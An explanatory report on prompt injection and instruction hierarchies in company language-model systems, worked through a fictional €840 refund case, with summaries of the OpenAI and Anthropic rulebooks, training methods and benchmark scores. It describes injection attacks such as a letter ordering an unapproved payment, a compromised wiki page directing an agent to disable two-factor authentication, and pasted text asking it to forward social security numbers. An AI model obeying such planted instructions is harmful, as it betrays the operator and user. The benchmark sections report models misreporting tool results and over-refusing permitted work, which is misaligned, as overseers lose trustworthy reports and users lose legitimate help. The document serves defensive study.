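# Prompt injection, conflicting instructions and altered tool results in company language-model systems

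## How a company's language-model system receives its instructions

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an instruction from someone who had no authority to give it. Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and write a continuation of it. Companies connect these models to mailboxes, customer records and payment systems, so what a model writes can send an email or pay out a refund. Such a system can do the wrong thing because of prompt injection, but also because it applies a rule the company has since replaced, or applies the right rule to a false report from other software. In each case the model acts on text that a person or program supplied, so operators and auditors need to understand how that text reached the model.

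### Assembling the context

A language model retains no information between requests. It generates each response from its training and the text sent with the request, which engineers call the context. A program called the harness assembles the context, sends it to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this procedure for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent (an agent is a model that acts through tools over several steps). A customer-service assistant's context would contain different text, but the procedure should be much the same.

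The harness starts by building a list. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, goes near the top, along with a description of each tool the model may use. Notes on the surroundings, such as the folder the agent is working in, come next, followed by the user's message. OpenAI's server fixes the order of the opening items and adds one of its own, so a company does not write quite everything its assistant receives. The server turns the list into one long text and the text into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model then produces new tokens, which form either an answer for the user or a request for a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the context and sends the whole context back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the user sees a reply.

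Each new version of the context begins with an exact copy of the last, as Bolin points out, so a sentence that came in with the third tool result is still in the context at the thirtieth. This changes only when the conversation gets close to the model's limit on the tokens it can handle at once. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter list of items that stand in for it. One of those items is an encrypted block, which makes it harder to find out later what the model was working from, because part of it is no longer readable text.

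### Roles, and why they are not a boundary

Each message in the context has a role, a label for where it came from. OpenAI (2025) lists five in its guide to the format of its gpt-oss models: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The names can mislead because the "system" message in this format holds information such as the current date and how hard the model should reason, while the company's own rules, which most people would call the system prompt, go in the developer message. The roles are also ranked for when messages conflict.

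The guide includes a worked example in which a user asks about the weather. The model receives the exchange as a single string containing, in order, the date, the operator's instructions, the list of tools, the user's question, the model's note that it needs the weather function, the call to that function, and the function's reply that it is sunny and 20 degrees. Only special tokens marking where each message begins and ends, and a short header naming its role, separate the operator's instructions from the weather report.

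Training teaches models to pay attention to these markers, and they often do, but nothing in their architecture forces them to. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) explains that a conventional model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers called an embedding, and that a given word gets the same embedding whether it appears in the operator's rules or in a stranger's email. The model has to infer from context which text to follow as instructions and which only to process. This inference is unreliable. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, even when the role label contradicts it.

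Zverev and colleagues tried to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model. Their method splits the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so the same word enters the model in one form as an instruction and in another as data. They trained several models of 7 to 13 billion parameters (small by current standards) on ordinary instruction-following examples that included no attacks. On one test of injected instructions, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and on another from 45.6% to 28.1%. This is a real improvement for so small a change, but it is far from a boundary, since more than a quarter of the attacks on the second test still worked.

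### Retrieval, memory and tools

A model's training data ends at some date and does not normally include a company's internal files. The usual way to supply the missing information is retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers, software searches a store of documents for passages that match the question and copies the best matches into the context. The model then answers from those passages as well as from its training. Memory works similarly, but its store holds notes from earlier conversations, so material from one conversation can reappear in a later one.

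The model cannot look up an order or move money by itself, so it makes a tool call. It writes a request in a set format, naming the tool and filling in the details. The harness runs the tool and returns the result as a message with the tool role. The model has no access to the database behind the tool, so this message is its only information about what the database contains.

Many companies connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* likens to USB-C, one plug that fits many devices. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program. A server offers tools or documents, a client connects to exactly one server, and a host runs the clients, enforces permissions and combines their results. The host keeps the full conversation, and a server should receive only what it needs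 and should not see into other servers. This isolation protects the servers from one another, but the host still combines their replies, so a reply from a carefully run internal database can sit in the context beside one from an outside service that nobody at the company has examined.

The standard is widely used, with close to half a billion downloads of its main software kits a month, according to release notes the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published in July. The same release removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to connect one call with the next now returns an identifier, such as one for a shopping basket, and the model has to copy it into the following call. These identifiers therefore also pass through the context as ordinary text. The maintainers recommend, but do not require, that client software check tool results before passing them to the model.

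Tools, external data sources and memory give outsiders more places to put text that a model will read. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) treats them as an enlarged attack surface, on top of the weaknesses an agent inherits from its underlying model.

### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when developers were starting to sell products built on GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model. In September of that year, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, given a text to translate, obeyed directions inside the text instead of translating it. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The phrase had already appeared on Twitter in May, but his post brought it into common use. Willison was concerned that developers were joining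 their own instructions to whatever a user typed and sending the result to the model as one string, which turned an amusing trick into a security hole.

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied two kinds of attack on GPT-3. Goal hijacking redirects the model to the attacker's purpose, and prompt leaking gets it to reveal the operator's instructions. Simple handcrafted inputs were enough for both, and the attacker needed little skill.

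These were cases of direct injection, in which the person typing to the system supplies the illegitimate instruction. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which that person is innocent. A model with retrieval reads web pages, emails and files that other people wrote, and any of those people can leave an instruction in them. Greshake and colleagues called this indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications. The attacker never logs in to the system and may be a stranger to its user. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, which a careful engineer would not accept from a stranger. Incidents in commercial products have since confirmed the concern.

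### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison's first post compared prompt injection to SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases. Careless websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed straight into an SQL command, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could read or destroy the data. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database engine treats the text as a value whatever it contains. Willison hoped for a model with the same arrangement, one input for instructions and another for data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that separate inputs looked extremely difficult, if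 not impossible, on the existing design of language models.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on computer security, has come to a similar view. In *Exercise caution building off LLMs* (2023), David C, its technical director for platforms research, advised organisations to treat language models like beta software, which they might not trust to make transactions for a customer. In December 2025, he argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous, because security staff who know SQL injection assume that prompt injection must have an equivalent fix. A database engine handles commands differently from data, and parameterised queries work by enforcing that difference. A language model only predicts the next token, so filters that look for attacks, training that favours real instructions and marks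 around untrusted text all try to impose a distinction that the technology does not have.

David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, an older term for a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so a company should assume the trick will eventually succeed and design its system to limit the damage. If the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. He also worries that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when much of the web already relied on databases, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults became common.

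"Inherently" may prove too strong for future designs, since Zverev and colleagues lowered the rate of successful attacks by using a rotation. But their method does not provide a guarantee, as a parameterised query does, and David C's advice is based on the lack of one.

Company policies are harder to classify as instructions or data than the documents in the usual examples of prompt injection. In David C's example, a candidate hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. The system should never follow instructions in a CV, so the CV is clearly data. A company policy often reaches the model through retrieval, as any other document does, but the assistant is supposed to follow it because the operator's instructions give the policy authority. Even if a model separated instructions from data perfectly, someone would still have to decide which retrieved documents count as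 instructions and make sure that the policy the model follows is the one in force.

### A refund of €840

A fictional retailer uses an assistant to handle refunds. A customer requests an €840 refund and attaches a letter. The retailer's current policy, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a manager's approval for any refund above €500, and no manager has approved this one. The system prompt contains instructions to follow the current refund policy and to check for approval with a tool that queries the retailer's records. The assistant's context includes the system prompt, the customer's message, the letter, the policy that a search returned and, a step later, the tool's reply. If everything works, the assistant finds the €500 limit and no approval, holds the payment and passes the request to a manager.

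Suppose the letter includes an instruction for the assistant to pay without a manager's approval. The policy in the context and the tool's reply are both correct, but the customer had no authority to give that instruction. If the assistant obeys it, it will make the payment. This is indirect injection because the assistant reads the instruction in a document, even though the user wrote the letter. It would be direct injection if the customer had typed the instruction into the chat.

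Or suppose the letter is harmless, but the search returns the retailer's 2024 policy, which set the limit at €1,000. The assistant compares €840 with €1,000, concludes that it needs no approval and pays. The rule it applies has changed, but a filter for injected instructions would not detect this, because the document is genuine and nobody has attacked the system.

In the last version, the letter is harmless and the policy is current. The assistant sees that €840 is over the limit and calls the approval tool, which returns "approved" even though no manager has approved the refund. An attacker may have altered the result, or the tool may have fetched the record of a different refund. Either way, the assistant has applied the instruction that should govern the refund, but to a false fact.

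In all three cases, the retailer's payment ledger would show €840 paid to the same customer. To tell the faults apart, an investigator would need the letter, the policy and the tool's reply as the assistant received them, and an independent record of what managers had approved.

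## Setting the order in which instructions are obeyed

An investigator can call the €840 payment a mistake only if someone has decided which text the assistant should have followed. Any text in the assistant's context, from the system prompt to the tool's reply, might contain a sentence that reads like a command. An order of authority ranks the sources of these texts to determine which one the assistant should follow when they conflict. The companies that train models publish these rankings, and a business that builds on a model inherits its ranking even if nobody at the business has read it.

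OpenAI sets out its order of authority, which it calls the chain of command, in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 gives the order and the procedure for applying it (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 arranged the document around five values and placed the chain of command under the first, faithfulness to human intent (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). After comparing the old and new texts, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the hierarchy is "fundamentally unchanged". The 2025 procedure is therefore still a sound guide.

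An auditor should note which version applies. Under the 2025 text, a model should follow the version that OpenAI trained it on and ignore earlier and later ones, so a company that has kept the same model since the summer is still working under the older rules.

### Five levels, and text with no authority

The highest level, root, consists of rules in the Spec itself, mostly prohibitions, that no message can override. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model should keep following its safety rules even though a system message announces a special testing mode in which it should drop them. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. The next level, system, holds rules that only OpenAI can issue but that may vary by product or by the user's age. The two levels had equal authority until September 2025, when OpenAI separated them to make clear which rules nobody can change in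 a conversation.

The developer level covers instructions from the company that builds on the model. The retailer's system prompt belongs to this level despite its name, and ranks below any system message that OpenAI inserts, which the retailer may never see. The user level covers requests from the person using the product. Guidelines are the lowest level, and even an implicit instruction can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. The developer and user levels also contain defaults, but only an explicit instruction changes those.

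One such default, which matters to anyone whose assistant can spend money, is that the model should keep the side effects of its actions small, prefer reversible steps and tell people about any side effects that remain. This was a root rule in the 2025 text, but the October 2026 revision moved it to the user level, as Mowshowitz noted with regret. A user's explicit instruction can now override it unless a higher-level instruction forbids that. A retailer that wants its assistant to stay careful about irreversible payments can put the requirement in the system prompt, where a customer's message cannot override it.

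OpenAI gives no authority to tool messages, the assistant's own earlier messages, or any quoted or untrusted text, image or recording inside another message. The assistant may still use the information they contain. For example, it can rely on a weather service's report that it is raining, but an instruction in the same reply to email somebody has no authority. Similarly, if the assistant told a customer on Monday that a refund needed no approval, that statement does not permit it to pay the refund on Tuesday, even if it affects the retailer's obligations to the customer.

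All this depends on the harness, because the application, not the model, sets the role of each message. OpenAI describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model, and unquoted plain text in a user message counts as an instruction from the user. If a harness pastes a customer's letter into the user message without quotation marks or another label, the letter, which had no authority, gains the user's authority. The programmer who wrote the harness caused this change, probably without noticing, and no attack was involved.

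### Finding the governing instruction

OpenAI has the assistant start by listing every candidate instruction in the Spec and in the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. Each candidate takes the authority level of the section or message that contains it. Everything else stays off the list unless an applicable higher instruction has delegated authority to it.

The assistant then removes candidate instructions for any of three reasons. One is that the instruction conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher one. In OpenAI's example, a sales assistant has authority to offer deals on the cars in a catalogue, and a customer orders it to sell a car for one dollar. The developer never named a minimum price, but no reasonable reading of the job includes that sale, so the assistant removes the customer's instruction.

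The assistant also removes an instruction if a later message at the same level contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. If a user asks for French and then for German, the assistant answers in German. If it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the assistant should lean towards treating the earlier messages as still relevant. "Later" refers to a message's position in the conversation, not the date a rule came into force. A search may place a 2024 policy after the 2026 one, so effective dates need a separate check.

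Finally, the assistant removes instructions that appear to be mistaken, such as a request from which the user has evidently left out a "not". This step takes judgment, because two careful readers could disagree about whether an odd instruction is a slip or a deliberate choice. OpenAI says the assistant should ask before doing anything with serious consequences. The assistant then follows the remaining instructions, and if it can't carry out some part of them, it should tell the user.

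Lower-level content also must not affect how the assistant interprets higher-level rules, whether that content is a command, a moral appeal or a clever argument about what the rules really mean. In OpenAI's tutoring example, the developer wants the assistant to give hints and never full solutions. When a student tells it to forget that and solve the problem, the assistant offers the next hint. Without this rule, the ranking would achieve very little, because anyone with low authority could get around a higher rule by arguing that it did not apply.

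### Delegation and unclear provenance

A higher instruction can delegate limited authority to a document, tool or other agent, and the assistant may then follow instructions from that source within those limits. Without delegation, "no authority" for documents and tool results would, taken literally, stop the retailer's assistant from applying a refund policy that a search returned. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that a model may also sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

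No one can delegate authority they do not have. If a customer tells the assistant to do whatever an attached letter requests, the letter's instructions have at most the customer's authority, which does not include waiving a manager's approval.

Following a document can be unsafe even when the user had the right to delegate authority to it. In an example from the Spec, a user asks the assistant to follow the IT department's new procedures on an internal wiki page. The assistant opens the correct page, but someone has compromised it, and it now mixes ordinary security guidance with directions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the assistant to notice that an IT department would not normally issue these directions, tell the user that the page may be compromised, and ask for confirmation before changing anything. In the version that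 OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant carries out the directions because the user told it to follow the page.

The example shows that a user delegates authority to a source for a particular purpose. Here the purpose was to make accounts safer, so directions that make them less safe fall outside the delegation. But this case is easy because the added directions contradict basic security practice. If a wiki page gave the wrong refund limit, it would look ordinary, and common sense would not reveal the error. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in October 2026 have answers so overdetermined that they do not teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

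Sometimes the assistant cannot tell who wrote an instruction. OpenAI describes a user who pastes an article on productivity into the chat and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search the user's mailbox for social security numbers and forward them. The text has no quotation marks around it, so under a literal reading of the procedure, this line counts as a user instruction. The assistant should write the summary, but before searching or forwarding anything, it should point out the line and ask whether the user really wants that.

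Asking for confirmation works less well in a system like the retailer's, because the person in the chat is the customer, who stands to gain from the payment and would presumably confirm it. A confirmation is useful only if it comes from someone with the authority to give the doubtful instruction, which for a refund above €500 means a manager. An agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask, in which case holding the action is the safer default.

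When agents delegate to other agents, OpenAI relies on an agreed scope of autonomy, which sets out the goals an agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI suggests storing this scope as a record that lists the permitted tools, the maximum cost, the deadline and any constraints on particular tools. Any agent that receives part of the work must operate under the same scope and respect later changes to it, including an order to stop. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 text adds that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or acting indirectly. A similar record would work just as well for documents. For example, a retailer could record who gave its refund policy authority, which decisions that authority covers and when it expires.

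### Strict order or judgement

Anthropic ranks instructions less strictly. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 names three kinds of principal, meaning a party whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (businesses such as the retailer) and users. Trust generally declines in that order, but an operator who gives clearly harmful instructions loses some of that trust. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Claude should treat an unexplained instruction from an operator much as a new employee would treat one from a manager, assuming a legitimate reason where one is plausible and giving less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants its models to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information.

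The two systems would produce the same result in most refund queue cases. They differ when an operator's instruction would harm users and no specific rule forbids it. Under OpenAI's order, the developer outranks the user, so the model follows the instruction unless a root or system rule excludes it. Under Anthropic's, the model weighs the harm to the user even if no rule covers the case.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends ranked, public rules. OpenAI argues that training models to decide which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society would mean deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them. Written rules let outsiders tell whether a surprising answer is a fault or intended, and give testers a standard to measure against. The model also sees only the current interaction and knows little about the user's situation or about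 safeguards elsewhere, so a rule can settle in advance what it would otherwise have to guess. OpenAI considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent model could work out the right behaviour from a goal such as "be helpful and safe". It replies that intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test, but cannot by itself choose between competing values. It expects ambiguity to cause more problems as models take on more work.

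No list of rules covers every situation, which is one reason to let a model use judgement. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder to manipulate, but argues that they lead to bad results when a model applies them rigidly in situations their writers never considered. It also worries that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, might generalise that protecting itself matters more than helping.

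OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its announcement of the latest revision, calls for models that use judgement where their instructions don't cover a case, as long as they stay true to what people want and accept human supervision. Constantin's (2026) press report, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, emphasises the same shift away from following instructions word for word. But the new text limits the use of judgement. The model may remind a user that they could later regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually want as a decision the user has made. Mowshowitz still sees rules of action in OpenAI's document and an emphasis on character in Anthropic's, and thinks the contrast has, if anything, widened.

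The point about manipulation seems the most important one for prompt injection. A model that decides by weighing reasons will also weigh those in a stranger's letter, and the letter's author can supply as many as needed. A strict order of authority prevents this, at least in theory. The compromised wiki page is evidence in favour of judgement, because the page had the proper formal authority and only judgement about its content could reveal the problem. A company can get some of the benefits of both by letting the assistant use judgement only to be more cautious. The assistant may then hold a payment because something looks wrong, but may never release one because an exception looks reasonable.

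### Separating instructions from data

Let *l*(*m*) be the privilege level of a message *m* in the context, with a larger number meaning more authority. Each message has an instruction component *I*(*m*) and a data component *D*(*m*), either of which may be empty. Suppose an instruction in *I*(*m*₁) conflicts with one in *I*(*m*₂). If *l*(*m*₁) is greater than *l*(*m*₂), the model follows the instruction in *I*(*m*₁). If the levels are equal, it follows whichever instruction came later. Nothing in *D*(*m*) enters the comparison, however high *l*(*m*) is. For example, when a system prompt quotes an angry customer as a sample of tone, the customer's quoted demands have no privilege, even though the system prompt has developer privilege.

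The levels are simple to assign because the harness tracks where each message came from. Dividing a message into instructions, *I*(*m*), and data, *D*(*m*), is much harder, because it can't be done by inspecting the message alone. The division depends on the other messages in the context, above all on what somebody with authority asked the assistant to do with the text. Suppose an email contains the sentence "Please send the signed contract to Dana by Friday." If the user asks for a French translation of the email, the sentence is data, and the assistant should translate it and send nothing. If the user asks the assistant to deal with the requests in the email, the same sentence becomes an instruction, with authority that comes from the user.

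This also explains why a ranking of roles cannot by itself determine which instructions a model should obey. In both versions, the email arrives through the same tool and with the same role, but the right behaviour is different.

### A company has more than five sources

The levels above suit a simple product with one developer and one user. A large retailer must follow the law, then its parent group's policy, then the refunds department's rules, then a manager's instructions for the week, while also handling customers' requests. OpenAI's root rules cover part of the legal level, since they tell models to avoid breaking the law. Group policy, department rules and the manager's instructions would normally all go into the developer message, where they have equal authority. If the group forbids refunds to a different bank card and the department allows them, then under the procedure the later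 instruction takes precedence. That rule may not apply when both instructions are in one message, because OpenAI wrote it for separate messages.

Zhang, Li and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University identify a general weakness of ranking instructions by role in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026). A model learns only a few role labels in training, usually fewer than five levels of privilege, and all instructions with the same label have the same rank. They give the example of a group chat in which administrators, moderators and ordinary members all speak to the model as "user". A programming agent has the same problem with guidelines from its system prompt, add-on skills and tool descriptions, which deserve different degrees of trust.

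Their proposal attaches privilege to the single instruction instead of the message. Zhang and colleagues define an instruction as the smallest unit of command that influences the model, so "translate to English; keep it concise" contains two. Let the instructions be *I*₁ to *I*ₙ, with privilege values *v*₁ to *v*ₙ. A function *f* wraps each instruction in a tag that shows its value, and the harness puts a general rule *M* in front of them all. The model receives

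*M* ∘ *f*(*I*₁, *v*₁) ∘ *f*(*I*₂, *v*₂) ∘ … ∘ *f*(*I*ₙ, *v*ₙ)

where ∘ means joining pieces of text end to end. The rule *M* tells the model to follow as many instructions as possible, to obey the one with the higher privilege when two conflict, and to obey the later one when their privilege is equal.

The tags come in two forms. In the ordinal form, 1 is the highest rank, so 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 12. In the scalar form, the larger number wins and any numbers can be used, so a new source can be fitted between two existing ones without renumbering the rest. Only the order of the numbers matters in either form, so in the scalar form 82 beats 61 just as 62 would. An instruction's position in the prompt matters only when there is a tie. The tags settle conflicts within a role, and the ordinary ranking of roles still takes precedence, so a customer's message could not outrank the system prompt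 whatever its number.

In the retailer's system prompt, the harness might give legal requirements rank 1, group policy rank 2, department rules rank 3 and the manager's weekly instructions rank 4. The group's ban on refunds to a different card then overrides the department's permission, wherever the two appear. The department's other rules still apply, because the model drops only the overridden instruction. One document can also contain several ranks. If the legal department dictated one sentence of the refund policy and the rest is house practice, that sentence can have rank 1 and the rest rank 3.

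Zhang and colleagues take the priority values as given. They expect the harness to assign them according to each instruction's source, using rules set by the developer of the model or application, and they rule out letting end users assign them. This has the advantage that a company can inspect and correct a rule in its own software. But if the harness mistakes a draft for group policy, it will give the draft the priority of group policy. The tags are also only text that a model has to interpret, and the leading models that Zhang and colleagues tested did so successfully in about 40% of tasks. For now, models can't apply the design reliably, so a hard limit on payments belongs in software outside them.

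A single rank cannot fully capture a source's authority, because authority in a company usually applies to a particular subject and has a limit. The head of logistics outranks a refunds manager on the organisation chart but has no say over refunds, and the manager may be able to approve a refund of €840 but not one of €8,000. The retailer therefore needs to record each source's scope beside its rank and check scope first, because ranks should be compared only for instructions within the sender's scope.

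### The refund, step by step

The system prompt's instructions to follow the current refund policy and check for approval are candidates at the developer level. The customer's request for €840 is a candidate at the user level. The policy came from a search and has no authority of its own, but the system prompt delegates authority to it. Its rule that refunds above €500 need a manager's approval is therefore also a candidate at the developer level. The letter and the tool's reply add no candidate instructions.

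The customer's request does not conflict with the approval rule. A customer may ask for any sum, but the rule governs what the assistant does next. Because the tool reports no approval, the assistant holds the payment and refers the request to a manager. An approval would have met the policy's requirement rather than overridden the policy.

If the letter contains the sentence telling the assistant to pay without approval, that sentence never becomes a candidate instruction, because nobody delegated authority to the letter. If a user types the same sentence into the chat, it becomes a candidate, but the assistant removes it because it conflicts with a developer instruction. The payment stays on hold either way, but an auditor should distinguish the two cases. A system that pays because of the letter has treated data as an instruction, while one that pays because of the chat message has correctly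 recognised a user's instruction but ranked it too high.

The procedure gives less help with the retailer's other two faults. The system prompt delegates to the current policy only, so the 2024 document has no authority, but no step in the procedure establishes which document is current or whether the tool's reply is true. With the right policy and a true reply, the decisions are these:

| Source | Authority | Scope | Decision |
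|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | How the assistant handles refunds | Follow it |
| Refund policy in force since 1 January 2026 | Delegated by the system prompt | Refund limits and approvals | Require a manager's approval above €500 |
| Customer's message | User | The customer's own request | Process the request, but do not waive approval |
| Customer's letter | None | Information about the purchase | Read it, but ignore any instruction to pay |
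| Approval tool's reply | None | Whether a manager has approved this refund | No approval found, so hold the €840 and refer it |

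## Testing whether a model keeps to that order

A published order of authority affects a model's behaviour only if the model has learned to apply it in training. Models learn this imperfectly, and they differ so much that the retailer needs to test whether its own assistant makes the decisions in the table above. Before testing, it helps to know what training does and where other people's tests have found failures.

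### Training models to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of training a model to follow an order of authority. They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems solved this problem by giving programs different privileges, and Wallace and colleagues wanted models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. They ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results, then trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic examples of such conflicts.

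Most later work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring is the hard part because a model can learn to write answers that a language-model judge wrongly scores highly, and it can often earn a good score by refusing everything. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) used answers that a program could check. Its 7,192 examples pair a system message with a user message, some in agreement and some in conflict, and the model has to reason about how the two relate before it answers.

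*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, gives each task a simple high-ranking rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that checks whether the answer obeys it. During training, a second model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the first model break the rule, tries it out and revises it. The tasks are deliberately easy, so a failure suggests that the model mishandled the ranking of instructions, not that it couldn't do the task. Refusing a request that only looks forbidden also counts as a failure.

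This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on conflicts between a developer and a user, which matter most to the retailer, rose from 83% to 95%, but its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The model got slightly worse at ordinary conversation, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalise needless refusal, robustness rose a little further, to 95.7%, but the score for helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, a drop that robustness tests alone would not have shown.

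In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into goals, which set out what to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how to do it. The two existing training datasets they examined had no examples of conflicts between goals, so they generated 9,544. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user tells it to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. The right answer puts tags around the user's command without carrying it out, so the model practises treating a command as data.

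Chen and colleagues measured conflict resistance, which is a model's score on a task with a conflict divided by its score on the same task without one. On four tests with more realistic conflicts, conflict resistance rose by an average of 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. Average performance on tasks without a conflict barely changed. In a few cases conflict resistance passed 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of excessive caution.

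Other researchers also changed how text enters the model, as Zverev and colleagues did with their rotation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a list of numbers, learned during fine-tuning, to each token's embedding to identify its source. The word "pay" is therefore represented differently in a system prompt and in a customer's letter. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds another learned embedding that lets the source signal vary from token to token. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, changed the training objective instead. They use five levels and penalise a violation more heavily when it overrides a higher level.

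### Scores on conflicts between two levels

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two early tests, both from 2025. In IHEval, models' performance dropped sharply when instructions conflicted, and stating the order of authority in the prompt helped little. In Control Illusion, models were influenced more by social cues, such as a claim that the CEO requires something, than by the role of the message.

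The most detailed test so far is *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by three researchers at the security company HiddenLayer. It has 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions and 365 controls without them. In one group of conflicts, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In the other, the user's request is legitimate but a tool result contains a contrary instruction. Some scenarios run in simulated programming, retail and health-support systems where the model chooses its own tool calls. The researchers ran 32 model configurations five times each.

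Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user's request over a tool result in 69.6%. They passed more than 96% of the controls in both groups, so most failures came from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task. A model could score well on one kind of conflict and much lower on the other. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on conflicts between the system prompt and the user, but 61.2% on those between the user and a tool result.

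Compliance varied widely between kinds of rule, which the averages don't show. When the system prompt banned every tool, models complied in only 53.2% of cases, compared with 89.5% when it banned a single named tool. This suggests that the retailer should name the payment tool in its rule about approvals. Models were also fairly good at ignoring instructions in tool results to disclose information or take an unauthorised action, but they resisted instructions to misreport a tool result's contents only 45.4% of the time. An assistant might therefore refuse to pay a refund and still give the manager a false summary of the customer's letter.

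A model could pass many of these scenarios by refusing to do anything. McCauley and colleagues checked 10,000 passes from the tool-result group and found that the model completed the user's task fully in 79% and substantially in another 17%, so refusal explains few of them. Their scenarios treat tool results as having no authority, so they do not test whether an assistant obeys a permission checker that the operator has told it to obey, which is how the retailer uses its approval tool.

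### More levels, and the effect of position

The test by Zhang and colleagues is much harder. It has 853 tasks, half of them programming exercises and half drawn from 46 kinds of agent, and uses tags to mark up to 12 ranks of instruction. The conflicts are undisguised. To pass a task, a model must satisfy every instruction that should prevail and, in the programming tasks, also write code that works. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. Errors in the test would keep even a perfect model below 100%, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least 80% is attainable.

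| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool result | Up to 12 ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 32.7% |

The first two columns come from McCauley and colleagues and the third from Zhang and colleagues. The all-or-nothing scoring accounts for some of the drop, but the number of ranks matters too. When Zhang and colleagues went from 6 ranks without conflicts to 12 ranks with up to 11 conflicts, while keeping the number of instructions to satisfy the same, accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points. GPT-5.4's score on the programming tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the highest reasoning setting. Models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. Shifting the numbers in the tags by up to three, without changing their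 order, changed GPT-5.4's pass or fail result on 16.4% of tasks, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs.

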